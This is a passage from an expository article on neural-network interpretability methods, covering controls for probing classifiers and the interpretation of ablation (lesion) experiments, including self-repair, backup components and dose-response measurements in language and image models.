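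*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This is reasonable up to a point, but the table shows that a linear probe can reach a selectivity of 20.6 on a network whose layers have learned nothing.

### Information and ease of extraction

A more basic objection is that asking how much information a layer holds may be the wrong question. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, started from the common description of probing as finding out how much the activations reveal about a property. Information theory has an exact measure of this, called mutual information:

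I(z; h) = H(z) − H(z | h)

H(z) is the uncertainty about the label without the activations, and H(z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. A probe's expected penalty L on new examples can never be lower than H(z | h), so H(z) − L never overestimates the information the activations carry about the label, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and that it makes no sense to penalise a probe for memorising, since knowing a language also involves a good deal of memory.

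They then showed that the answer is known in advance, because the network's activations h must contain as much information about the label z as the sentence s does. The network computes h from s alone, and no computation can add information about z that s lacked, so I(z; h) ≤ I(z; s). Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same activations, so s can in principle be recovered from h, which gives I(z; s) ≤ I(z; h). A perfect probe would therefore measure how well a sentence determines its parts of speech, which is a fact about the language. It would give the same result for any network that gives different sentences different activations, whether or not the network had been trained.

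Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues gave less extreme results, since real probes are imperfect. They compared BERT, a transformer whose activations for a word depend on the sentence around it, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced it to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText. BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better in all eleven at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, but its advantage was never more than about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

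In Turkish, fastText left 0.13 bits less uncertainty about parts of speech than BERT did. In theory this is impossible, because BERT's activations determine the word and so contain all the information in fastText's vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had too few examples to learn how to recover the word from BERT's activations.

This is also the main reply to their argument. A network can't add information to a sentence, but it can make information easier to use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as another way to understand probing and say that ease of extraction needs a proper definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed one. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the enemy's plans in full, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the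 code. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information for an observer who can use only a limited family V of predictors:

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

H_V(z | h) is the lowest expected penalty that any predictor in V can achieve. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, training a linear probe on a large sample estimates usable information directly. Computation can increase usable information, as decoding a message does, so a later layer can have more of it than the input.

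Another proposed measure, *description length*, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov used this measure to account for a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy, without having to tune the probe for selectivity.

Both measures still depend on which probes the researcher allows. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answer that DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length, would give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.9% accuracy, only slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each position in the text, reached 88.0%. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have reported that the activations hardly encoded the answer. For explaining the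 network, the most relevant information is presumably what the rest of the network can extract from the activations, and its attention heads can also combine information from several positions.

### Properties the network does not need

Even information that is easy to extract may have nothing to do with the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only pairs in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences in the past and present.

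In one design, the probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in the network whose task did not require it and 82.9% in the comparison network, where guessing would have given 50% in either case. Ravichander and colleagues also tested the grammatical number of subjects and objects. Across four designs and three properties, removing the need for a property never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorizing particular words, because the words that indicated the answer differed between the training and test sets.

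Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense in that design fell from about 82% to 61%. A researcher who attributed all of the higher score to the task would have been wrong about most of it. But accuracy with random vectors stayed above chance, whether or not the task required the property.

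In an artificial task, a network read two strings of a's and b's and decided whether they began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with fewer neurons encoded it less and did the task just as well, which suggests that a network with more neurons than it needs may encode information it never uses.

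These networks were small and of a kind that transformers have largely replaced. The ordinary networks may have used tense, but the comparison shows that a successful probe is no evidence that they did. Ravichander and colleagues think researchers can learn more from a failed probe, though *Reasoning Theater* shows that the fault may lie with the probe.

### Comparing with random networks

If the words alone can support a good probe, a network that has learned nothing should support one too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, using a BERT with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they tested many places without correcting for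 the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues fed the random BERT 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. Several correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. This alone is weak evidence, because with many components, some will correlate with any set of labels by chance, as happened with the salmon. But a simple probe also scored above chance on sentences it had not trained on.

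The probe succeeded because even a random network turns different words into different activations, and reviews that contain "terrible" tend to be negative. The activations encoded sentiment in the sense that a researcher could read it from them, but this doesn't show that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

The remedy is a random-network baseline, which Méloux and colleagues turn into a statistical test in their appendix. They compare the trained network's score with the scores of 100 random copies of it and compute

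p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The smallest possible p is about 0.01 with 100 random copies and just below 0.05 with 20, so the test can take little compute.

They first applied it to a trained BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer encoded sentiment with a large effect size compared with guessing, meaning that the difference was large relative to the variation in scores. No layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the effect size rose in the later layers. The probe therefore gave no good evidence that BERT had learned something about sentiment, even though it would have passed the usual comparison with chance at every layer. BERT may still have learned something that a larger sample would reveal.

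In probes for parts of speech, the trained BERT beat the random networks only in its middle layers, and the effect sizes were much smaller than when it was compared with always guessing the most common label. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already easy to read from the input word vectors.

Their third test concerned a claim that language models learn where places are in the world. They probed a small model, Pythia-160m, for location. At the last layer, probes on the random networks still accounted for about 38% of the variation. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better, by about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. The gap may be this large partly because the random networks differ little from one another, but it is good evidence that training added something.

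Researchers also have to decide which weights to randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them, so their baseline tests what the layers add to the vectors. Méloux and colleagues randomised everything to test what training added anywhere in the network. Ravichander and colleagues' experiment with word vectors suggests that the two baselines would give quite different results. Méloux and colleagues call the random-network test a very low bar, since they think the deeper problem is that the available evidence often fits several explanations.

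### Using a hypothesis to choose the control

The controls so far replace either the labels or the network with noise. A hypothesis about where the data came from allows a more exact comparison. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on a million short programs for a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid, and a list of actions that led from one to the other, such as "move" and "turn right". The text never showed the grids in between, and Jin and Rinard wanted to know whether the network learned to represent them anyway.

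Jin and Rinard described how the examples were produced using a structural causal model, a diagram of variables with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In this model, each grid and the action that follows it determine the next grid. They used this model to specify what to probe for after each action, namely the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock. For probing, they used new programs and replaced the final grid in the text with the starting grid, so that the text no longer showed the result.

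An MLP with two hidden layers was right about 51% of the time on some of these states. But the network might have stored only the list of actions, leaving the probe to learn the rules and compute the robot's position itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the same network and texts but computed the labels with different meanings for the actions. "Turn right" turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward, and "move" turned it right. If the probe were computing everything from a list of actions, it should do about equally well under either set of rules. Its accuracy was about 15 points lower under the false rules, so the network's activations evidently suited the rules it had trained on.

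The argument has a precise form. Let acc(M, M′) be the accuracy when the network trains on data from rules M and the probe uses labels from rules M′. Jin and Rinard want to know how much worse the probe would do on the true rules if the network had trained on false ones, which is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M). Measuring that directly would mean training a second network. But if acc(M, M′) is at least as high as acc(M′, M), then

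acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

Measuring the right-hand side takes only one network and a second round of probing. If it is positive, the left-hand side is too. Jin and Rinard also require the false rules to be no harder than the true ones for a network trained on them. They argue that both conditions hold because they only swapped the meanings of actions, which leaves the two tasks symmetrical.

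The comparison with the false rules reversed one conclusion that raw accuracy would have suggested. The 51% came from states after six to ten actions, which the network had seen as final grids in training. On states after fewer or more actions, which it had never seen as final grids, the same kind of probe reached about 58%, but its advantage over the false rules was only about 7 points, less than half the advantage on states after six to ten actions. The raw score was probably higher because it is easy to work out where a robot is after one or two actions.

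A poor choice of false rules can hide a real effect or create a spurious one. When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right, the difference in accuracy was close to zero, because the robot usually ended up in a mirror image of its true position and the false labels were too similar to the true ones. In an earlier study, they also made the actions for placing and picking up markers turn the robot instead. This gave the probe more movements to follow, so accuracy could have fallen just because the task was harder.

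The false rules also made it safer to use a powerful probe. An MLP had the same opportunity to learn by itself under both sets of rules, so nobody had to guess in advance how much it could learn that way. On most measurements, the deeper probes showed a larger difference than the linear one.

Jin and Rinard's hypothesis describes how the text arose. It is not yet an explanatory model of how the network writes programs, but it gave them variables to look for and a control of about equal difficulty. Few subjects offer both. To probe for parts of speech this way, for example, a researcher would need to know what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

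### Encoded but not necessarily used

Suppose the researcher from the opening example applies these controls and finds that her probe predicts grammatical number accurately from the tenth layer, even for nouns it wasn't trained on, and much better than from random networks or the words alone. She can then say that the layer encodes number, that a linear probe is enough to read it, and that training made it easier to read. If she repeats the analysis at every layer, she can also say which layers this is true of. An accurate probe can be useful in itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, treats probes as classifiers to run alongside a language model, and for that purpose they mainly need to be accurate.

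She still can't say that the layer contains a variable for number. A linear probe adds up signals from across the layer, so it may have combined several features that the network keeps separate, as it could with the two units digits in the addition example. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang's MLP often labelled names such as the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, and they suspected that it had combined one sign that a word was a name with another that it ended like a plural.

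A researcher who can use a probe to read grammatical number from a model's activations still can't say that the model uses the number to choose its verbs. According to Belinkov, this is because the probe is trained after the network, and learns to predict the property without any reference to what the network does next. Ravichander and colleagues mention a study of machine translation in which a probe could read tense from the part of the system that processed the original sentence, but some of that information seemed to be lost before it reached the translation. To find out whether information matters to the output, researchers have to interfere with the network. Amnesic probing, for example, removes a property from the activations and checks whether the network's behaviour changes.

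## What a lesion can show

The effect of a lesion is the change in a score m, such as accuracy on a task, when a researcher replaces a component's activation a with another value a′:

effect of the lesion = m(a) − m(a′)

A positive effect means the network did worse after the lesion. The effect's size depends partly on which score the researcher uses, how much they disable at once, and what value they choose for a′.

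### The replacement value

The usual choices for a′ are zero, the activation's mean over many inputs, and its value on another random input (resampling). Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations in a language model are seldom zero. Setting one to zero can therefore hurt performance even if the component contributes nothing to the task, as happened in the networks with planted circuits.

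Replacing a component's activation with its mean is usually less disruptive, but the component may never take that value either. For example, if a neuron's activation is always −1 or 1, its mean may be zero. Resampling avoids this problem because the component takes the new value on some input. But it replaces the component's information with information about another input, rather than just removing it.

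The three choices also move the activation by different amounts. If it has mean μ and variance σ² across inputs, the average squared change is:

| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² |
| Mean | σ² |
| Resampled value | 2σ² |

Replacing an activation with a resampled one typically moves it about 1.4 times as far as replacing it with the mean. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) compared the two methods on the twelve blocks of an image classifier. Resampling did significantly more harm in seven blocks and significantly less in none, which they attribute to this larger change in the activation.

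A larger change to a unit's activation can do less harm than a smaller one. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied networks that classify small photographs and found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean activation. These networks turned negative values into zero, so zero was probably a normal activation for many of their units.

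### Random damage of the same size

A fall in accuracy after a lesion does not by itself show that the network needed what the component computed, because any disturbance of that size at that point might have done as much harm. Kousar and Zia tested this on MambaVision, an image classifier with attention blocks and Mamba blocks. The Mamba blocks read the parts of an image in sequence and update a running state.

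Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. As a control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in shuffled order, so that each went to the wrong neuron. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They defined the content effect as

C = accuracy after the shuffled change − accuracy after the real lesion

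Every test used 50,000 images. In the smallest version of MambaVision, lesions to single blocks lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amounts. The average C was −0.016 points, and the real lesion did significantly more damage than the shuffled change in only one of the twelve blocks.

The damage depended mostly on where the change entered the network. Changes of about equal size, relative to the residual stream, reduced performance by 0.58 points at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. Without the control, a researcher might have concluded that the attention block computed something more important. Even with the control, Kousar and Zia can't say whether attention blocks are sensitive because of their type or their position, since attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks within a stage of the network.

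The test can detect content that affects accuracy. In five of the twelve layers of DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, the real lesion did significantly more damage than the shuffled change, by up to 4.2 points. In two others the shuffled change did more. In the first layer it lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real lesion, probably because shuffling put large values into neurons that normally have small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore tried a second control on MambaVision that flipped signs at random but kept each neuron's magnitude, and the results hardly changed. They also note that lesioning MambaVision's blocks did little damage to begin with. Relative to that damage, content affected accuracy about as much as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

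Ablating all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately. Shuffled changes to the same blocks lowered it by 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle throughout each stage so that the changes still reinforced one another. The network could evidently do without any one of these blocks as long as it had the others, so single lesions greatly understated the blocks' combined contribution.

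### Selective units and important units

Many exploratory studies look for units that respond to one kind of input, on the assumption that these matter most to the network. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption in three image classifiers. They measured each unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds only to dogs scores 1.

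They then set each unit to zero and measured the damage. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

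Redundancy may explain part of this result. If several units detect dogs, the network can lose any one of them and still detect dogs. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) mentions one study that removed many units together and concluded that selectivity was beneficial after all, and another that found units tuned to edge orientation to matter more than other units. In the language model studied in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one readable unit distinguished words like "the" from words with more content, yet ablating it hardly changed the model's predictions. The model carried the distinction in many units, so the paper recommends ablating the direction they share.

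A lesion also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units, because it tests a network that trained with them present. Leavitt and Morcos studied this by penalising selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) used a similar approach and found that selectivity is important for learning in the first rounds of training, a role that a lesion to the finished network would miss.

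In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) ablated groups of units in four image classifiers and found only a weak relationship between the units that linear probes picked out and the units whose loss did damage. A unit's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the damage better. They think linear probes work as well as they do because the two sets of units overlap.

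### Double dissociation

Suppose a lesion ruins a model's verb agreement and leaves its arithmetic intact. Agreement may be the more fragile task, so that any damage would affect it first. If a second lesion elsewhere has the opposite effect, fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and many have taken it as evidence that the brain has a separate module for each task.

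The psychologist David Plaut challenged this inference in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He studied a small network that pronounced written words by first working out their meanings. It had no separate parts for concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract ones, such as "fact". Yet damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more, and severe damage to its "clean-up" units impaired its reading of concrete words more. The clean-up units pulled an approximate meaning towards the nearest exact one. Concrete words benefited more from this because they had more features of meaning.

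The two lesion sites had different functions, but neither was dedicated to concrete words or to abstract words. As with the transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong, the experimenter's categories didn't match the system's parts. Plaut could say what the parts did because he had a working model of the reader. He also compared lesions of equal size at the same site that differed only in which connections they happened to destroy. The results varied enough that he doubted conclusions researchers had drawn from single patients.

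### Language units

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing its response to sentences with its response to strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, made the same comparison in language models, using 240 examples of each. They treated each number that one layer passes to the next as a unit, so an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units. They used the name "language units" for those that responded most selectively to sentences.

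Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Ablating the top 1% of its units made it repeat the word "fool" instead, but ablating the same number of random units did not change the usual ending. Across ten models, ablating only the top 0.125% of units lowered scores on language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

So a preference for sentences is a good guide to units these models need, at least for language, but it doesn't show that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a separation between language and other abilities isn't evident in their models. The models receive every task as text, so a model that can't process sentences fails at all of them. A page from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place, nonetheless compares the lesions to strokes that impair language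 "while everything else is intact".

Random units may also be too weak a control. Hanna and colleagues raise the possibility that these lesions hit outlier neurons, which have unusually large activations. Zeroing such a neuron disturbs the network more than zeroing a typical one. A control matched for size, like Kousar and Zia's, would help separate the two explanations.

The method did less well on other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for reasoning in only three of ten models, and units specialised for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, in only four. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, then ran a larger test on 16 models. They located theory-of-mind units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs,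 and mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones.

Ablating the most active 1% of units did not hurt performance significantly more than ablating random units. On one mathematics test, ablating the *least* active units did the most damage. This may be because activations can be negative, so setting the lowest ones to zero is a large change. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the mathematics units hurt performance more than ablating the theory-of-mind units. A researcher who had tested each lesion only on its matching task would have missed this.

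The effect of lesions on grammar depends on the kind of unit ablated. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern lowered accuracy on it by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), targeted lesions inside attention and feed-forward layers lowered accuracy by about 3%, and random ones by less than 1%. But in the same study, targeted lesions to units in the hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers, did no more harm than random ones.

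Hanna and colleagues studied the question using circuits, which they require to be both necessary and sufficient for a task. A component whose ablation destroys an ability may be only one of many parts the ability needs. They found circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Circuits for different grammatical tasks had few components in common, which is evidence against a single language network. But a circuit for one grammatical task performed other grammatical tasks better than tasks such as reasoning. Whether grammatical tasks share a mechanism therefore depends on whether that means sharing components or having circuits that work across tasks, and both definitions are reasonable.

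All of this work locates abilities, which narrows the search for a mechanism and can show where an intervention will have an effect. Vilas and colleagues illustrate what is still missing with an example from neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they understood the parts much better once somebody proposed the steps of the computation.

### Comparing lesioned models with stroke patients

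Symptoms are another kind of evidence. If a damaged model makes the same mistakes as a person with brain damage, the two might work in similar ways. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tested a model with 13 billion parameters that accepts pictures and text. They multiplied some of the weights in one layer by random factors, then gave it two clinical tests, naming pictures and completing sentences.

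Fridriksson and colleagues sorted the model's errors into types, such as words with a related meaning ("goat" for "sheep") and words with the wrong sounds. A regression trained on stroke patients then used the mixture of errors to predict how much damage each of 24 brain regions would have. For comparison, they found the five patients whose errors were most like the model's and averaged their actual brain damage. From a database of 410 patients, they used 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion.

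The predicted damage resembled that of the matched patients more than that of five random patients in 67% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence conditions. Chance would give about 50%. On average, the correlation rose only slightly, by 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

This comparison uses nothing from the language model except its errors. Both brain maps come from patients, one through the regression and the other through the five closest matches. An invented list of error rates within the patients' range would probably produce two maps that agree about as well. The match doesn't take into account which layer the experimenters damaged, so the percentages give no evidence about what that layer computes.

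The model made errors of meaning most often after damage to its middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 20 of 40. But similar symptoms can have different causes. Stroke patients who give no answer are often still trying to find the word or its sounds, whereas the model gave no answer mostly when the damage was extreme, perhaps because it could no longer generate text. Errors of sound were also much rarer in the model than in patients, since it handles text in whole words or fragments and never has to assemble sounds. Fridriksson and colleagues say that the match between the model and patients does not imply a shared mechanism.

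### Locating a fact and editing it

If researchers have found where a model stores a fact, they might expect that to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this expectation with causal tracing. The method is close to the reverse of a lesion. The experimenter first corrupts the input and then restores one part of the network's normal activity to see how much of the right answer comes back:

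tracing effect = p(correct answer | noisy subject, activation restored) − p(correct answer | noisy subject)

In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of a sentence about where the Space Needle is. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. If restoring the activations at a certain layer brings the probability back up, those activations carry information about the answer.

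Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They then edited each fact with ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's inventors had chosen to edit layer 6 because of tracing results, but edits at that layer were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

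ROME achieved an average of 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation in success to predict. The choice of layer probably explains so much of that variation because editing the last layer works badly. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship between tracing results and edit success with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also devised an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing did predict success on that task, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

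One likely reason is that an edit can add something to the residual stream that outweighs the old answer, without finding or erasing the old fact. It can do this at a layer where tracing shows little sign of the fact. So tracing may correctly show where the information flows and still be a poor guide to editing, because it doesn't show how later layers would combine the old information with the new.

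### Self-repair

Lesions are also hard to interpret because other components can change what they contribute afterwards. This is called self-repair when it partly preserves the network's behaviour. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces the first report to Wang and colleagues' work on the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary and John. In that circuit, heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated them, other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over part of the job. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after removing whole layers of a larger model and called it the Hydra effect.

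McDougall and colleagues offered a partial explanation. One head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. When a lesion weakens the prediction, this head has less to suppress, so it lowers the score by less. This looks like a repair, although the head works the same way as it did before the lesion.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text. A language model gives every possible next word a score, or logit. Since the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, a researcher can calculate how much each head adds directly to the correct word's logit, which is the head's direct effect. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount. They therefore defined

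self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resampled the heads of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on a million words and word fragments, and made similar measurements on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

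They did identify two contributors. One was a set of neurons that normally erase part of what earlier components have written, with different neurons active on different inputs. The other was layer normalisation, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to this final step,

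change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Normalisation also makes the choice of replacement value matter again. Setting one head to zero sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been helping, because the replacement changed the length of the stream so much.

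### Finding backups

Self-repair makes both the ablated component and its backup look unimportant. In GPT-2 small, ablating the three main name movers lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57. A backup may do almost nothing until the name movers are ablated, so ablating it alone has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component to any method that scores components one at a time in the intact network.

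Their method measures each candidate's effect twice. If S is the set of main components and u a candidate,

score of u = (size of u's effect with S removed) − (size of u's effect with S present)

An irrelevant component scores near zero because it has little effect in either condition, and a component that matters equally in both scores zero. A backup scores high because its effect grows once the main components are removed.

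In GPT-2 small, the score ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time. The figure was 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact network, and 76.7% for the best that used only the network without its name movers. To test whether it mattered which heads were removed, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at similar depths that caused about as much harm. The success rate fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

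The method needs a starting hypothesis about which components belong to S. In GPT-2 small, earlier researchers had already identified the name movers and most of what they do. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models. Adding the highest-scoring components to a circuit improved it more than adding the same number of randomly chosen ones, but those models had no established list of backups to compare with.

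### Lesions as doses

Finding a backup doesn't show how it responds. It might switch on when it detects that something is missing, or it might have been responding to the main component all along. A single lesion can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares only two conditions. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the disturbance in steps.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, such as whether a landmark is in one city or another. In each model they found a core of one or two neurons that carried between 52.7% and 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a* its activation on the partner statement. Their midpoint is m = (a + a*)/2 and their difference is Δ = a* − a. Setting the neuron to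 a value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it favours neither verdict, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement.

This scale shows why ordinary lesions give erratic results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2, well past the value for the false statement. For another pair, with activations of 5 and 3, setting it to zero gives λ = −4, so the same lesion is twice as large on this scale. Replacing the activation with a mean can also miss the midpoint of a particular pair, and replacing it with a resampled value gives a different λ with each random choice.

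Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other parts of the model responded. They studied directions, mostly the outputs of single neurons or attention channels, whose weights linked them to words about truth or falsity. At each dose they swapped one direction's activation for its value on the partner statement and recorded how much of the model's preference for the correct verdict disappeared. This is the direction's contribution, E. They proposed that it follows a straight line when λ is between −1 and 1:

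E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core favours neither verdict, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own is 1 and γ is −3, it contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the intact model (λ = 1), so it works against the correct verdict. It contributes 1 at λ = 0 and 4 at λ = −1. If someone compared only the intact and lesioned models, the direction would look like a backup activated by the lesion. Under the law, it responds to the core in the same way throughout, and the lesion only removes the signal it was opposing.

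The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions that the core could influence. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which have a positive γ and pass the core's signal on. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 before running the experiment at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation (R²) at the new doses, depending on the model. A component that switched on at a threshold would have produced a bend rather than a straight line.

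They could also partly predict the size of γ without running the model, by measuring how closely the direction the core neuron writes in matches the directions the other component reads. The rank correlation between this match and the size of γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. In the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. At least some of the apparent backups in that circuit were therefore already responding to the name movers before the name movers were removed.

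Earlier lesion studies removed components and recorded what changed. Ahmad and colleagues instead stated which variable the core carries and how other components should respond to it, which let them predict the results of experiments before running them. Their model covers only the relation between the core and the other directions, not how the network computes whether a statement is true.

The evidence for the law is also narrow. A reliable slope shows that a direction responds to the core, but not, by itself, that the response is linear. The new doses lay between doses already used for the fit, where many smooth curves would have predicted nearly the same values. Beyond λ = −1, the response levelled off. The proportion of counterweights may differ among directions whose weights have no obvious link to truth or falsity. Apart from the Mary-and-John circuit, Ahmad and colleagues tested only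 true-or-false questions with one-word answers, in models of seven to nine billion parameters. Rushing and Nanda had found their noise in ordinary text, which often has no natural opposite input from which to calculate a dose.

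## Probing and lesioning the same representation

A probe can find a property that a network never uses, and a lesion can do damage without showing what information the network lost. Researchers therefore often combine the two in a design called causal probing. They train a probe to read a property from the activations, remove or change what the probe reads, and measure the effect on the network's behaviour. The researcher studying verbs would remove only the direction her probe uses for grammatical number, instead of disabling the whole tenth layer. If the model then got verbs wrong but did everything else properly, she would have evidence that it uses grammatical number.

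As with any probe, a researcher would have to choose in advance which property to look for. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that she would also have to decide whether to look for it in single neurons, in directions or in some non-linear form.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this design to BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's final activations. The classifier's weight matrix W has one row, or direction, for each label. They then replaced each activation vector h with Ph, the part of h perpendicular to every row. If W has a single row, this ablates one direction. Since WPh = 0, the classifier now gives every word the same scores.

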